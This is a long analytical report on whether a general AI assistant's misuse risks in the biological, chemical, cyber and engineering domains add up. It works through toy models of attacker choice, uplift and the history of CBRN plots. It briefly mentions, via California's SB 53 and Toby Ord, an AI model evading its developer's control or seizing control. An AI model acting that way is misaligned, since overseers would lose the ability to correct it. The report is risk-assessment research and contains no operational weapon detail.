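# Do the catastrophic misuse risks of a general AI assistant add up across domains?

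## What would it mean for the misuse risks of one AI model to add up?

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system, by a person, a group or a state, to cause harm on a very large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists misuse as one of three classes of risk, alongside malfunctions and the systemic effects of wide deployment. Developers and researchers mostly study misuse one field at a time, asking whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon and, separately, whether it could help somebody break into a company's network. But the same model drafts contracts, explains chemistry and writes software. If it adds some risk in each of several dangerous fields, its total risk might be the sum of those amounts, or it might be a good deal less or more.

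A general assistant is an AI model that can help with almost any intellectual task, including dangerous ones. Lawmakers use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks (*California SB 53 September 2025*, reproduced in the online archive AGORA, 2025).

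This report divides possible mass harm into four domains: biological, chemical, cyber (breaking into or sabotaging computer systems) and engineering, which covers explosives, radiological and nuclear devices, drones and attacks on infrastructure. Other people divide it differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in a single class. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the leading AI companies' safety rules, models cyber and biological misuse but leaves out chemistry. The choice of domains affects how the risks add up, because anyone who merges chemistry with biology has already decided how those two risks combine. The list may also be incomplete. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns that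 AI may help people create dangerous technologies that nobody can now predict, noting that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight; or the model's evasion of control. This definition covers more than misuse, which Anterola and colleagues define as an AI system assisting a human actor in causing harm, because a model can evade its developer's control without anyone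 misusing it. It also seems to exclude some misuse, such as a gang directing a model step by step through a cyberattack, because the cyber clause applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight. The casualty and damage thresholds are still a useful measure of severity for all four domains.

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm they do, compared with what they could manage without the model. An answer they could have found in a library gives them no uplift, so its size depends on the baseline used for comparison. SB 53 exempts information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model's help with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Under either baseline, a developer can't discount uplift because a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.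 Measuring uplift is harder than defining it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on biological, chemical and other risks, calls studies of human performance the most direct method but uses automated tests as a stand-in.

To turn uplift into risk, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities for each route to harm: the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a success does. The product is the expected harm. They calculate it with and without the AI model, and the difference is the model's contribution. A model can raise any of the three quantities. It may make each attacker more effective, and it may lead more people to try. The attacker pool is everyone who might try, meaning the people, groups and states with a motive to cause mass harm.

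### Bostrom's urn and the people who would use what comes out of it

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known account of how a new technology and a small number of malicious people could together produce a catastrophe. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, so at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless states gain far greater powers to police individuals and to govern world affairs jointly. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of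 the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is over a billion people, more than twenty million times the casualty figure in SB 53.

Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to produce. Bostrom's central example is a thought experiment in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Keeping the method secret would fail, because other physicists would discover it. A ban on the materials would fail too, since they are everywhere. Sooner or later hundreds of individuals would each destroy a city, out of ideological hatred, for extortion, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the actions of a few make devastation extremely likely.

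A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same people could instead spend that year making a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would have to release it.

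Bostrom uses "the apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would deter them. That would be more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. They can do harm only if they are able as well as willing, so Bostrom asks of any technology how many of the people it empowers belong to the residual.

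A general assistant fits the urn metaphor badly. Its developer has made one invention, but it resembles several balls drawn at once because it may put within an attacker's reach a pathogen, a toxic chemical, an intrusion and a device, none of which he could have managed before. The assistant is not itself a weapon. It mostly darkens balls drawn long ago, making existing technologies more dangerous by making them easier to use. Bostrom describes an early period in which a dangerous technology demands specialist skill, so that screening the staff of a few laboratories could keep it out of the wrong hands for some years. A model that supplies specialist skill on request would shorten that period. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues that whether a ruinous technology exists depends on accidental facts about the world as well as on physics.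 For example, a pathogen that can start a pandemic in one population may be harmless in another with different immunity. The free availability of a capable assistant is another such fact, and it can change the colour of many balls at once.

Bostrom does amend the metaphor by suggesting strings between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. The strings explain why one discovery leads to the next. They don't explain who will use the results, because the urn contains only discoveries. The residual does not quadruple when its members gain three more methods, because they are the same eight thousand people with a wider choice. Someone who counts balls will be inclined to miss this and count four dark balls as four risks.

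Treating the attackers as one group is a simplification, as Bostrom's own footnote on malicious hackers shows. He lists motives for hacking, such as extortion, political ideology and curiosity, that resemble those he imagines for nuclear destruction, but he thinks far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to hack. A ransomware gang wants its victims alive and able to pay. So the people who would cause cyber harm may be mostly different from those who would attempt mass killing, and how much the two groups overlap is an empirical question.

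None of this requires the urn to hold a black ball. Bostrom considers it an open question whether it does, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't. Nielsen describes roughly the opposite view, which he calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own extinction near-inevitable. He prefers to think of a continuum between the two views. Even in a friendly world, a general assistant could help somebody kill fifty people, or five thousand, so it would still matter whether its risks add up.

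### The sum, and three answers

Asking whether a general assistant's misuse risks add up means comparing the risk it adds with the sum of the risks added by four single-domain models. One model would help attackers only in biology, and the others only in chemistry, cyber or engineering. Each would be released alone into a world otherwise like the present one. Releasing all four together would produce nearly the same world as releasing a general assistant, so comparing those two worlds would reveal very little. Nobody can carry out the separate releases, so every claim that the risks do or do not add up is partly a claim about hypothetical worlds.

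The risk a general assistant adds can be much smaller than the sum of the risks that single-domain models would each add. In a made-up case, ten people a year each make one attempt at mass harm in one of four domains, and without AI each has a 1 per cent chance of success in any domain. A biology-only model raises the chance in biology to 3 per cent, so all ten choose biology and the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. If a single-domain model has the same effect in each of the other domains, the four gains of 0.2, measured separately, sum to 0.8. The general assistant offers a 3 per cent chance in all four domains, but the ten people still make only ten attempts, so it adds 0.2, a quarter of the sum. If there were instead forty people, ten tied to each domain by training or conviction, each single-domain model would add 0.2 and the general assistant would add 0.8,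 equal to the sum.

The case for adding the risks rests on that second picture. Attackers have particular methods as well as particular grievances. A sect that has spent years on one kind of weapon does not take up another because a chatbot is good at it. A well-defended network stops a hacker, but the obstacles facing a poisoner are entirely different. If the people and obstacles differ, and nothing learned in one domain helps in another, the total risk is the sum of the risks in each domain. People also add risks when they have no better model. Anterola and colleagues add their cyber pathways as if they were independent, "for transparency", but acknowledge that stolen passwords, which their model counts separately from ransomware, can be used in ransomware attacks. They recommend that a mature model replace the addition with a tree of linked attacks.

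On the opposing view, the total risk is much smaller than the sum of the risks in each domain, because an attacker has limited money and limited time before somebody notices him, and he will use all of it on the method most likely to succeed. The total is also smaller if the domains share the same obstacles. Someone whom the police catch early, or who cannot do careful practical work, fails at biology, chemistry and bomb-making alike, so adding the domains counts the same few capable attackers repeatedly. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and class only the planning stage as chiefly a barrier of information; the barriers at the other stages are physical, institutional or a matter of hands-on skill. If attacks in other domains are similar, a model that mainly supplies information leaves the attacker facing much the same obstacles in every domain.

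The same chain of stages can also support the opposite conclusion, that the total risk exceeds the sum. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. Suppose a plan needs skill in two domains, and help with either part doubles the plan's chance of success. Two single-domain models would each add an amount equal to the original chance, or twice that chance in total. A general assistant that helped with both parts would quadruple the chance, adding three times the original. If one part were hopeless without help, a model that covered only the other part would add nothing. As an example of a link between domains, 80,000 Hours considers a cyberattack on its own unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but thinks one might give a malicious group the information it needs for a biological weapon. This argument assumes that attackers are ambitious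 enough to attempt complicated plans, and that the model can remove obstacles in several domains at once.

All three views could be partly right. Some attackers may switch methods, others may stick to one, and a few may combine several. The total risk would then depend on the proportion of each. It could equal the sum of the separate risks by coincidence, if the reduction from domains sharing the same attackers cancelled the increase from combined skills.

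### Expected harm, or the chance of one catastrophe

The answer also depends on what "total risk" means. Writers on the subject use the phrase to mean either expected harm, which counts every successful misuse in proportion to the harm it does, or the chance that at least one catastrophe happens within some period.

The two can differ widely. For a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, open to the public through an ordinary API, Anterola and colleagues estimate about 68 billion dollars of extra expected cyber harm a year. Roughly 73 per cent of that comes from phishing, business email fraud and commodity malware, in many small incidents that fall far below SB 53's billion-dollar threshold. The figures are rough because the inputs are mostly the researchers' own assumptions, and the underlying estimate of present-day cybercrime ranges from 100 billion dollars a year to a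 trillion. Still, a total that includes these losses mostly measures everyday crime, and counting only incidents above the SB 53 thresholds would leave most of them out.

Probabilities also don't add up the way amounts of harm do. Four independent risks of 1 per cent give a 3.9 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, almost the same as their 4 per cent sum. Four independent risks of 40 per cent sum to 160 per cent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 87 per cent. When the individual risks are large, the total therefore falls well short of the sum, even if the domains have no attackers in common.

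If attempts are proportional to the size of the apocalyptic residual, halving the residual halves the expected harm. But Bostrom guesses that it would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a given black-ball technology would need one willing user to devastate civilisation, or a hundred, or several thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a residual of eight thousand people therefore helps only if the number needed is between four and eight thousand, which is about a thirteenth of the range on a logarithmic scale. If fewer are needed, enough people remain. So the number of distinct attackers behind the four domains matters a great deal for expected harm, but much less for the chance of ruin by a weapon that needs very few users.

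## When does a total equal the sum of its parts?

The risk that a general assistant adds can exactly equal the sum of the risks in each domain, but only for a particular kind of attacker. The easiest way to identify that kind is to start with a very simple model of how attackers choose and drop its assumptions one at a time.

The analysis starts with a world in which nobody manages mass harm without AI, so the baseline is zero and all harm counts as uplift. The pool of attackers is the same whichever AI models developers release, and each person in it makes at most one attempt. Each person's attempt in a given domain with an AI model's help has a single expected harm, which stays the same whether or not he could also have had help in other domains. This rules out complementarity, where two capabilities together add more risk than the two added separately. Finally, each person ranks his options,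 including doing nothing, and takes the highest-ranked one open to him. He may rank them by expected harm, but he may also prefer the cheapest method, the one least likely to kill him, or the one his movement has always used.

Suppose the general assistant is released and one of these people picks chemistry. He must prefer chemistry to doing nothing, so he would have made the same attempt, with the same expected harm, if a chemistry-only model had been the only model available. The chemistry term of the sum already includes his attempt. The same reasoning applies to everyone else in the pool. All the harm in the total is therefore also in the sum, and since no term in the sum is negative, the total can't exceed the sum.

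The sum may well contain more. The same man might have turned to biology if biology had been the only thing on offer, in which case the biology term counts him a second time. Write h(i, d) for the expected harm when person i attempts domain d. Then:

total = h(i, his pick from the full menu), added over all persons i

sum = h(i, d), added over all persons i and over every domain d that i would attempt if it stood alone

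The sum of the risks in each domain exceeds the total risk by the expected harm of the second, third and fourth choices that people would have settled for if their first had been unavailable. The two are equal only when nobody's second choice carries any expected harm, either because they would refuse to pursue it or because they would have no chance of succeeding.

The total has no guaranteed lower bound unless we know how people choose between domains. If they always pick the domain where their expected harm is greatest, opening another domain can't make any of them less dangerous, so the total is at least as large as the largest single-domain risk. With four domains, that is at least a quarter of the sum.

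Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who has the resources for plan A or plan B but not both. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and plan B has a 60 per cent chance. Adding the two gives 0.9 expected successes. But an attacker who knows only those figures will choose B, so the expected number of successes is 0.6.

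Brown and Cox point out that real attackers investigate before they commit. If this attacker can find out beforehand whether each plan would work, he carries out A whenever it would succeed, which is 30 per cent of the time, and B whenever A would fail and B would succeed, which is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6). His total chance of success is now 72 per cent. That is nearer to the sum of 90 per cent, and the missing 18 points are the chance that both plans would have worked, when he needs only one. Brown and Cox call this the lowest-risk case for the defender, because in every other case an attack is certain. But the defender can expect more successful attacks than from an attacker who simply guesses. A general assistant could do some of this research for the attacker, since, unlike a single-domain model, it can compare plans from different fields.

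### Shared attackers, in invented numbers

All the numbers in the next few examples are invented. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, defended the use of toy examples after a critic, Ezell, complained that theirs came with no proof that the methods would scale. They answered that a small example is enough to disprove a general claim. That seems right, but a toy example that refutes "the risks always add up" doesn't show how large the real total is.

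Suppose three single-domain models would each carry a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe if released alone. A general assistant covering all three domains would carry a 2.97 per cent chance if the risks came from three separate groups of attackers acting independently. It would carry a 1 per cent chance if they all came from one group that made a single attempt a year and was equally likely to succeed in any domain. If the groups partly overlapped, the total would fall in between. For example, half of each domain's risk might come from attackers tied to that domain, and the other half from a shared group that would use whichever domain offered the best prospect. The tied attackers would then contribute 0.5 per cent in each of the three domains and the shared group would contribute 0.5 per cent once, for a total of about 2 per cent.

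A plain sum counts a year with two catastrophes twice. Correcting for this lowers the total only from 3 to 2.97 per cent, because the events are rare. Correcting for a fully shared pool lowers it by two percentage points, nearly seventy times as much. An analyst who replaces the sum with the formula for independent events therefore still leaves the much larger overlap uncorrected.

If four domains carry equal risk and a share s of each domain's risk comes from flexible attackers, the total is the sum of the four risks multiplied by (1 − 0.75s). The total falls to half the sum only when s reaches two-thirds. The next section covers the evidence on how flexible real attackers are.

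This formula also assumes that a flexible attacker is equally dangerous in every domain, and most people aren't. For example, with an AI model's help, a microbiologist and a programmer might each have a 10 per cent chance of a successful attack in their own field and a 2 per cent chance in the other's. A biology-only model would then produce 0.12 expected successes, and so would a cyber-only model, for a sum of 0.24. A general assistant would produce 0.20, because each attacker would stay in their own field. The total is five-sixths of the sum, even though the same two people are behind both risks.

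If a better AI model raised both 2 per cent chances to 10 per cent, each single-domain risk would rise from 0.12 to 0.20 and their sum from 0.24 to 0.40, but the total risk would stay at 0.20. Tests that measure how much an AI model helps outsiders in each domain would show the danger growing quickly, although the only change in this example would be that two people had gained an alternative they didn't need.

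### When another option lowers the total

Suppose ten attackers each make one attempt. An attempt causes 1,000 expected deaths in domain A and 100 in domain B. If only A is available, all ten use it and the expected toll is 10,000. If only B is available, the toll is 1,000. If both are available and half of the attackers prefer B, the toll is 5 × 1,000 + 5 × 100 = 5,500. That is half of the 11,000 obtained by adding the two separate tolls, and well below the 10,000 from domain A alone.

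Attackers who cared only about the expected number of deaths would hardly prefer B. But suppose that an attempt in A has a 1 per cent chance of killing 100,000 people, and an attempt in B has a 50 per cent chance of killing 200. Someone who gets one try and wants it to work could easily choose B. The answer then depends heavily on which of the two meanings of total risk we use. Adding B as an option cuts the expected deaths by 45 per cent, but it raises the chance that at least one attack kills more than fifty people, SB 53's threshold, from about 10 per cent to 97 per cent.

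Expected values add even when events depend on one another, so the expected harm from the general assistant is the expected harm from the biological attempts plus that from the chemical attempts and so on. As a lecture at Gresham College (2026) explained, correlation makes a risk affect everyone at once without making it more frequent. An insurer who covers a thousand houses has the same average bill whether the fires are correlated or independent, but a much worse worst year if they are correlated.

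Adding separately measured risks goes wrong when each domain's contribution changes because attackers have other domains to choose from. In the fully shared pool with three domains, suppose the attackers end up in each domain a third of the time. Each domain then contributes a third of a percentage point, and the contributions add up to exactly 1 per cent. Testing three single-domain models would instead give 1 per cent for each, or 3 per cent in total, because the attackers in each test have only one domain available.

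A related error comes from multiplying averages. The calculation that Anterola and colleagues use for misuse, attempts times chance of success times harm, resembles an older counter-terrorism formula, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Cox (2008) listed that formula's limitations for guiding the protection of American infrastructure, including that it doesn't adjust for correlations between its components and that the risks analysts estimate with it are not additive. Correlation matters, for example, when ten attackers make one attempt each. Nine are clumsy and unambitious, with a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 people, and one is able and ambitious, with a 50 per cent chance of killing 10,000. The expected toll is 5,009 deaths. Multiplying ten attempts by the average chance (5.9 per cent) and the average harm (1,090 deaths) gives 643, about an eighth of the expected toll.

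The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reaches a different conclusion from Cox, finding it philosophically suitable to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences. "A function of" is looser than "the product of", and the two positions are compatible if analysts calculate the risk from each attacker, or at least each type of attacker, before adding the results.

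### What a baseline above zero changes

People commit mass harm without AI, so a realistic baseline isn't zero. In the earlier example of ten people and four domains, each single-domain model led to 0.3 expected successes a year. Adding these four figures gives 1.2, but that total counts the baseline of 0.1 four times. Only the gains over the baseline, 0.2 for each model, can be added.

A baseline can make the total equal the sum even when every attacker is flexible. Suppose a man's unaided chance of success is 5 per cent in chemistry and 1 per cent in biology, and AI help raises these to 8 and 4 per cent. A biology-only model adds nothing, because he still does better with chemistry unaided. A chemistry-only model adds 3 percentage points, and so does a general assistant, so the total equals the sum. If he had no chance of success without AI, the same aided chances would give a sum of 12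 points and a total of 8. Part of the double counting therefore disappears wherever attackers already have one method that works fairly well.

The upper bound can also fail when there is a baseline, because the proof required that no term in the sum be negative, and subtracting a baseline can make some terms negative. Suppose an attacker's unaided chemical plan would cause 100 expected deaths. With an engineering-only model, he switches to an easier attack with 60 expected deaths, an uplift of minus 40. A chemistry-only model raises his chemical plan to 300 expected deaths, an uplift of 200. The sum is 160. With both kinds of help, he prefers the improved chemical plan, so the general assistant adds 200, which exceeds the sum. The bound still holds if attackers rank their options by expected harm, because then help can't make any attacker less harmful. More generally, it holds as long as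 no single-domain model leads people to give up a deadlier attack.

It is hard to predict the effect of such a diversion from past attacks. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical record of about 2,100 attacks, in which type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and type B 11 per cent. Yet both elite and ordinary attackers did better at type B. Elite attackers succeeded 50 per cent of the time at A and 91 per cent at B, and ordinary attackers 5 per cent at A and 10 per cent at B. Type A had the higher overall rate because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary ones nearly all of type B. Someone who saw only the overall rates would want to strengthen the defences against type A and wouldn't worry much about pushing attackers towards B, where either kind would roughly double their chance of success. A domain's past success rate partly reflects who chose it, so it is a poor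 guide to how a newcomer would do there with an assistant's help.

### Defences, menus and the number of attempts

The proof also assumed that the defences in each domain are the same in every world. In Brown and Cox's first example, a successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can cut that to 100,000 by concentrating on one plan, or to 200,000 for either plan by spreading the budget across both. If plan A were the only possibility, the defender would concentrate on it and expected deaths would be 30,000. For plan B alone they would be 60,000, so the sum is 90,000. When both plans are possible and the attacker can research both, the defender's best choice is to spread the budget. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.72, and expected deaths are 0.72 × 200,000, or 144,000.

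This comparison follows from Brown and Cox's figures, though they don't draw it. One attacker with a single attempt and no way of combining his plans creates 1.6 times the sum of the separate risks. All of the excess comes from the defender having to prepare for two threats with money that used to cover one. Whether a general assistant would have the same effect depends on how much of the defence is specific to a domain. Filters on DNA orders do nothing against network intrusions, whereas a police informer may be useful against either.

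Stable rankings also matter. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who learns how the defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed, so he chooses the third. His view of an option depends on what else is on the list, so we can't infer from this choice what he would do if that option stood alone.

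The total is less than the sum if people who would make attempts in several domains are each limited to one. If someone has enough time and money to make an attempt in every domain, the sum correctly counts them in each one. That is more plausible for phishing than for building a weapon, since a criminal can send a million emails without giving up his other plans. The sum also leaves out people who would never have looked for a biology-only model but can easily reach an assistant that millions already use for homework and spreadsheets.

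### Attacks with several steps

The chances of success at each step of an attack multiply, so a plan with two steps, each with a 0.1 chance, has a 0.01 chance overall. The steps require skills in different domains, and help with either step raises its chance to 0.5. A single-domain model raises the plan's chance to 0.05, a gain of 0.04, so the separate gains from two such models, one for each domain, sum to 0.08. A general assistant helps with both steps and raises the plan's chance to 0.25, a gain of 0.24.

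If help multiplies the chance of success at the first step by m and at the second by n, and the plan's unaided chance is p, the plan's chance rises by p(m − 1)(n − 1) more than the sum of the two separate gains. Here that excess is 0.01 × 4 × 4, or 0.16. It is zero if either multiplier is 1, so the assistant has to help with both steps. The excess grows quickly with the number of steps. If help raises the chance at each of four steps from 0.1 to 0.5, the plan's chance goes from one in ten thousand to one in sixteen, a gain 39 times as large as the sum of the four separate gains.

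Those ratios look alarming partly because the starting point is so low. The attacker may also have other options. If he has a one-domain plan with a 0.3 chance of doing similar harm, he will use that instead of the two-step plan, and the 0.24 does not count toward the total. Complementarity raises the total only when the combined plan is more likely to succeed than his best one-domain plan, or does so much more harm that he accepts worse odds. This report later covers the evidence on whether such plans exist.

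The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival, reached his figure for AI with a product of this kind. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he puts the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance that we survive that transition in charge of our own future at 80 per cent. That leaves a 20 per cent chance that we don't, and half of 20 per cent is 10 per cent. The second number in such a product must be the chance of the second event given that the first has happened, as it is here.

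People often estimate the chance of completing a plan by multiplying the average chances of passing each step, as though the steps were independent. Suppose one of ten attackers can pass both steps of a two-step plan and the other nine would fail both. The average chance of passing each step is 0.1, so the product is 0.01, but the average chance of completing the plan is 0.1. If help with the first step gets four more people through it, they still fail at the second, and the average chance of completing the plan stays at 0.1. If help with both steps gets those four through, the average chance rises to 0.5. When one underlying ability decides every step, help with all of them may raise the chance of success a lot even if help with any single step doesn't raise it at all.

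Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar point against models that multiply probabilities across successive layers of protection from AI catastrophe. Commenting on a taxonomy of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, he argues that structural relationships between the layers make disaster more probable than it might first seem. If whatever defeats one layer tends to defeat the next, the layers together protect less than the multiplication implies.

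The habit of multiplying comes from engineering. To assess a power network, engineers draw its generators, lines and breakers, work out which are in series and which in parallel, and combine their failure rates accordingly. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that this carries over to AI systems, which are hard to break into such components and may fail in ways no diagram shows. They recommend estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise probabilities. Misuse adds a further problem, even if the AI system behaves predictably. The steps of an attack resemble components in series, but the domains don't resemble components in parallel, because parallel components all run at once, while an attacker chooses one domain and leaves the others unused.

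### The order in which domains arrive

The amount of risk a domain contributes is not fixed, because the terms change with the options. The table takes two domains from each invented example and adds them one after the other.

| Invented example | First domain alone | Second domain alone | Second domain, once the first is available | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared pool, equal chance by any route | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1% |
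| Ten attackers, half of whom prefer B (A comes first) | 10,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths | −4,500 deaths | 5,500 deaths |
| Microbiologist and programmer | 0.12 successes | 0.12 successes | 0.08 successes | 0.20 successes |
| Two-step plan | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

In the second row, reversing the order changes everything except the last column. If B comes first, it adds 1,000 deaths, and A then adds 4,500. Game theorists sometimes average over all possible orders, a rule known as the Shapley value, which would credit A with 7,250 deaths and B with minus 1,750. These figures sum to the correct total, but they don't describe a decision anyone faces. A developer about to release an AI model faces one particular order, in which other companies' models are already out. The extra risk from the new model's help with biology may be close to zero if attackers already have a good alternative, or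 several times the stand-alone figure if that help supplies the missing step in a plan whose other steps earlier models have made easy.

Even with no attackers involved, the benefit of reducing one risk can depend on which others have already been reduced. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked people to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the survival chances multiply. If the chances are 4 per cent and 40 per cent, raising the first to 9 per cent gives an overall chance of 3.6 per cent, while raising the second to 80 per cent gives 3.2 per cent. The participants spread their money more evenly than was optimal and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival.

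This effect fades when the risks are small. In a discussion of the study, Elga agreed that it makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and noted that Ord says the same in an appendix to *The Precipice*. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 per cent, a small improvement to the first is worth only 10 per cent more than the same improvement to the second. Order dependence among attackers persists even when the risks are small. If every chance in the microbiologist and programmer example were divided by a thousand, the second domain would still add two-thirds of what it would have added alone.

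### How Ord combines risks

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, with engineered pandemics at one in 30 and AI at one in 10. He treats total existential risk as a common yardstick for particular risks. That works, as the EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains, because existential catastrophes are supposedly all about equally bad and differ only in probability. Misuse catastrophes can differ greatly in severity. An attack that kills sixty people and one that kills a million both count as catastrophes under SB 53, and adding their probabilities produces a number with no clear meaning.

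*A Critique of The Precipice*, though written to criticise the book's sixth chapter, calls its treatment of how risks combine very solid. It highlights Ord's point that correlation changes how much each risk contributes to the total, and that when the correlation is high, the more probable risks contribute a disproportionate share. For example, his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics sum to 13.3 per cent, and if the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 13.0 per cent. If a pandemic catastrophe occurred only in futures that also had an AI catastrophe, that chance would be 10 per cent. Preventing the AI catastrophe would then cut the total by two-thirds, while preventing the pandemics would not change it.

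That overlap arises when both disasters happen in the same possible future, which the total counts only once. Attackers who must choose between methods create the opposite pattern. If a group uses its one attempt on biology, it makes no chemical attempt, so the two catastrophes exclude each other and their probabilities can simply be added. Ord needs to account only for correlations because all his estimates describe the same world, this century as he expects it to go, including the technologies he expects to exist. His estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics already allows for whatever else the people behind them might have done. Separate tests of an AI model's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities each give something closer to an estimate for a world without the other two capabilities. Adjusting those three estimates for correlation can't produce a total for a world with all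 three.

Even within a single world, the categories can be added only if they don't overlap. Ord lists both an AI system that seizes control and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI among the threats, and the essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* leaves open which of these he means to cover. If a group engineered a pandemic with an AI model's help, it could fall under AI or pandemics depending on how the categories are read, and someone adding them carelessly would count it twice.

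## Do the different domains draw on the same attackers?

How far the total risk falls below the sum of the risks in each domain depends largely on how many attackers are flexible about which domain they use, and nobody has measured that. The closest thing to evidence is the record of who has tried what, which differs greatly depending on whether the attackers were pursuing mass death for its own sake, money, a political aim, or the interests of a state.

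### Plots with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The fullest public record of non-state attackers is the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The database covers ideologically motivated incidents, including failed attempts and plots that never became attacks. Even an abandoned plan shows which weapon somebody wanted.

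*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the database with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Breaking taboos*, an article on why insurgents turn to these weapons, counts 224 actual uses among those events. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a later update with 593 events up to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. About 77 per cent of the events involved a chemical agent, 22 per cent a biological one, 10 per cent radiological material and 3 per cent an attempt to get nuclear material. The attacks killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about two per attack or attempt. Most of these attackers killed far fewer than the fifty people in SB 53's definition, so the record is mainly evidence about small attacks and failed plans.

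START sorts the events by ideology. It also keeps a second database of identifiable individuals, which goes back to 1932 and includes ordinary criminals, whom the first database mostly leaves out.

| Motive, as START codes it | Events, 1990–2024 | Attacks and attempts | Identified people, 1932–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 168 |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 18 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 46 |
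| Criminal | 43 | 12 | 178 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 23 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 56 |

None of these labels implies that an attacker wants mass death. The cults probably come closest, and most of the other ideological groups have political aims that a catastrophe might or might not serve. The criminals weren't all after money, since many were trying to hurt an employer or a business rival. They were also the deadliest people acting alone. Twelve individuals each killed five or more people, 203 in all, and Binder classes them all as criminals.

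Some of these people pursued more than one type of weapon. In 51 of the 593 events, about 9 per cent, the plotters explored both chemical and biological agents. The overlap is larger in the database of individuals. START used to list people who had pursued chemical or biological weapons separately from those who had pursued radiological or nuclear ones, which made it hard to spot anyone who had tried both. The merged list has 541 people, of whom 416 pursued chemical agents, 245 biological and 19 radiological. Those three figures sum to 680, 139 more than the number of people. At most 19 people can appear under all three headings, so at least 120 of the 541, or 22 per cent, must appear under more than one.

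Some of those 120 may never have changed weapons themselves. Binder explains that a person can be listed under several types because they belonged to a group that used several. The biological category also includes toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and which don't spread from person to person. Toxins were involved in about half of the biological events and in every biological attack or attempt since 2011. A poisoner who moves from an industrial chemical to ricin has changed domains in the database, but is still far from being able to start an epidemic.

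On the other hand, most of these people had little reason to stick to one weapon. Binder finds that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skill or experience. An amateur with no expertise in either field gives up none by switching between them. The few sophisticated biological cases, however, were the work of criminals with inside access, and someone whose method depends on a laboratory job can't easily switch to another method.

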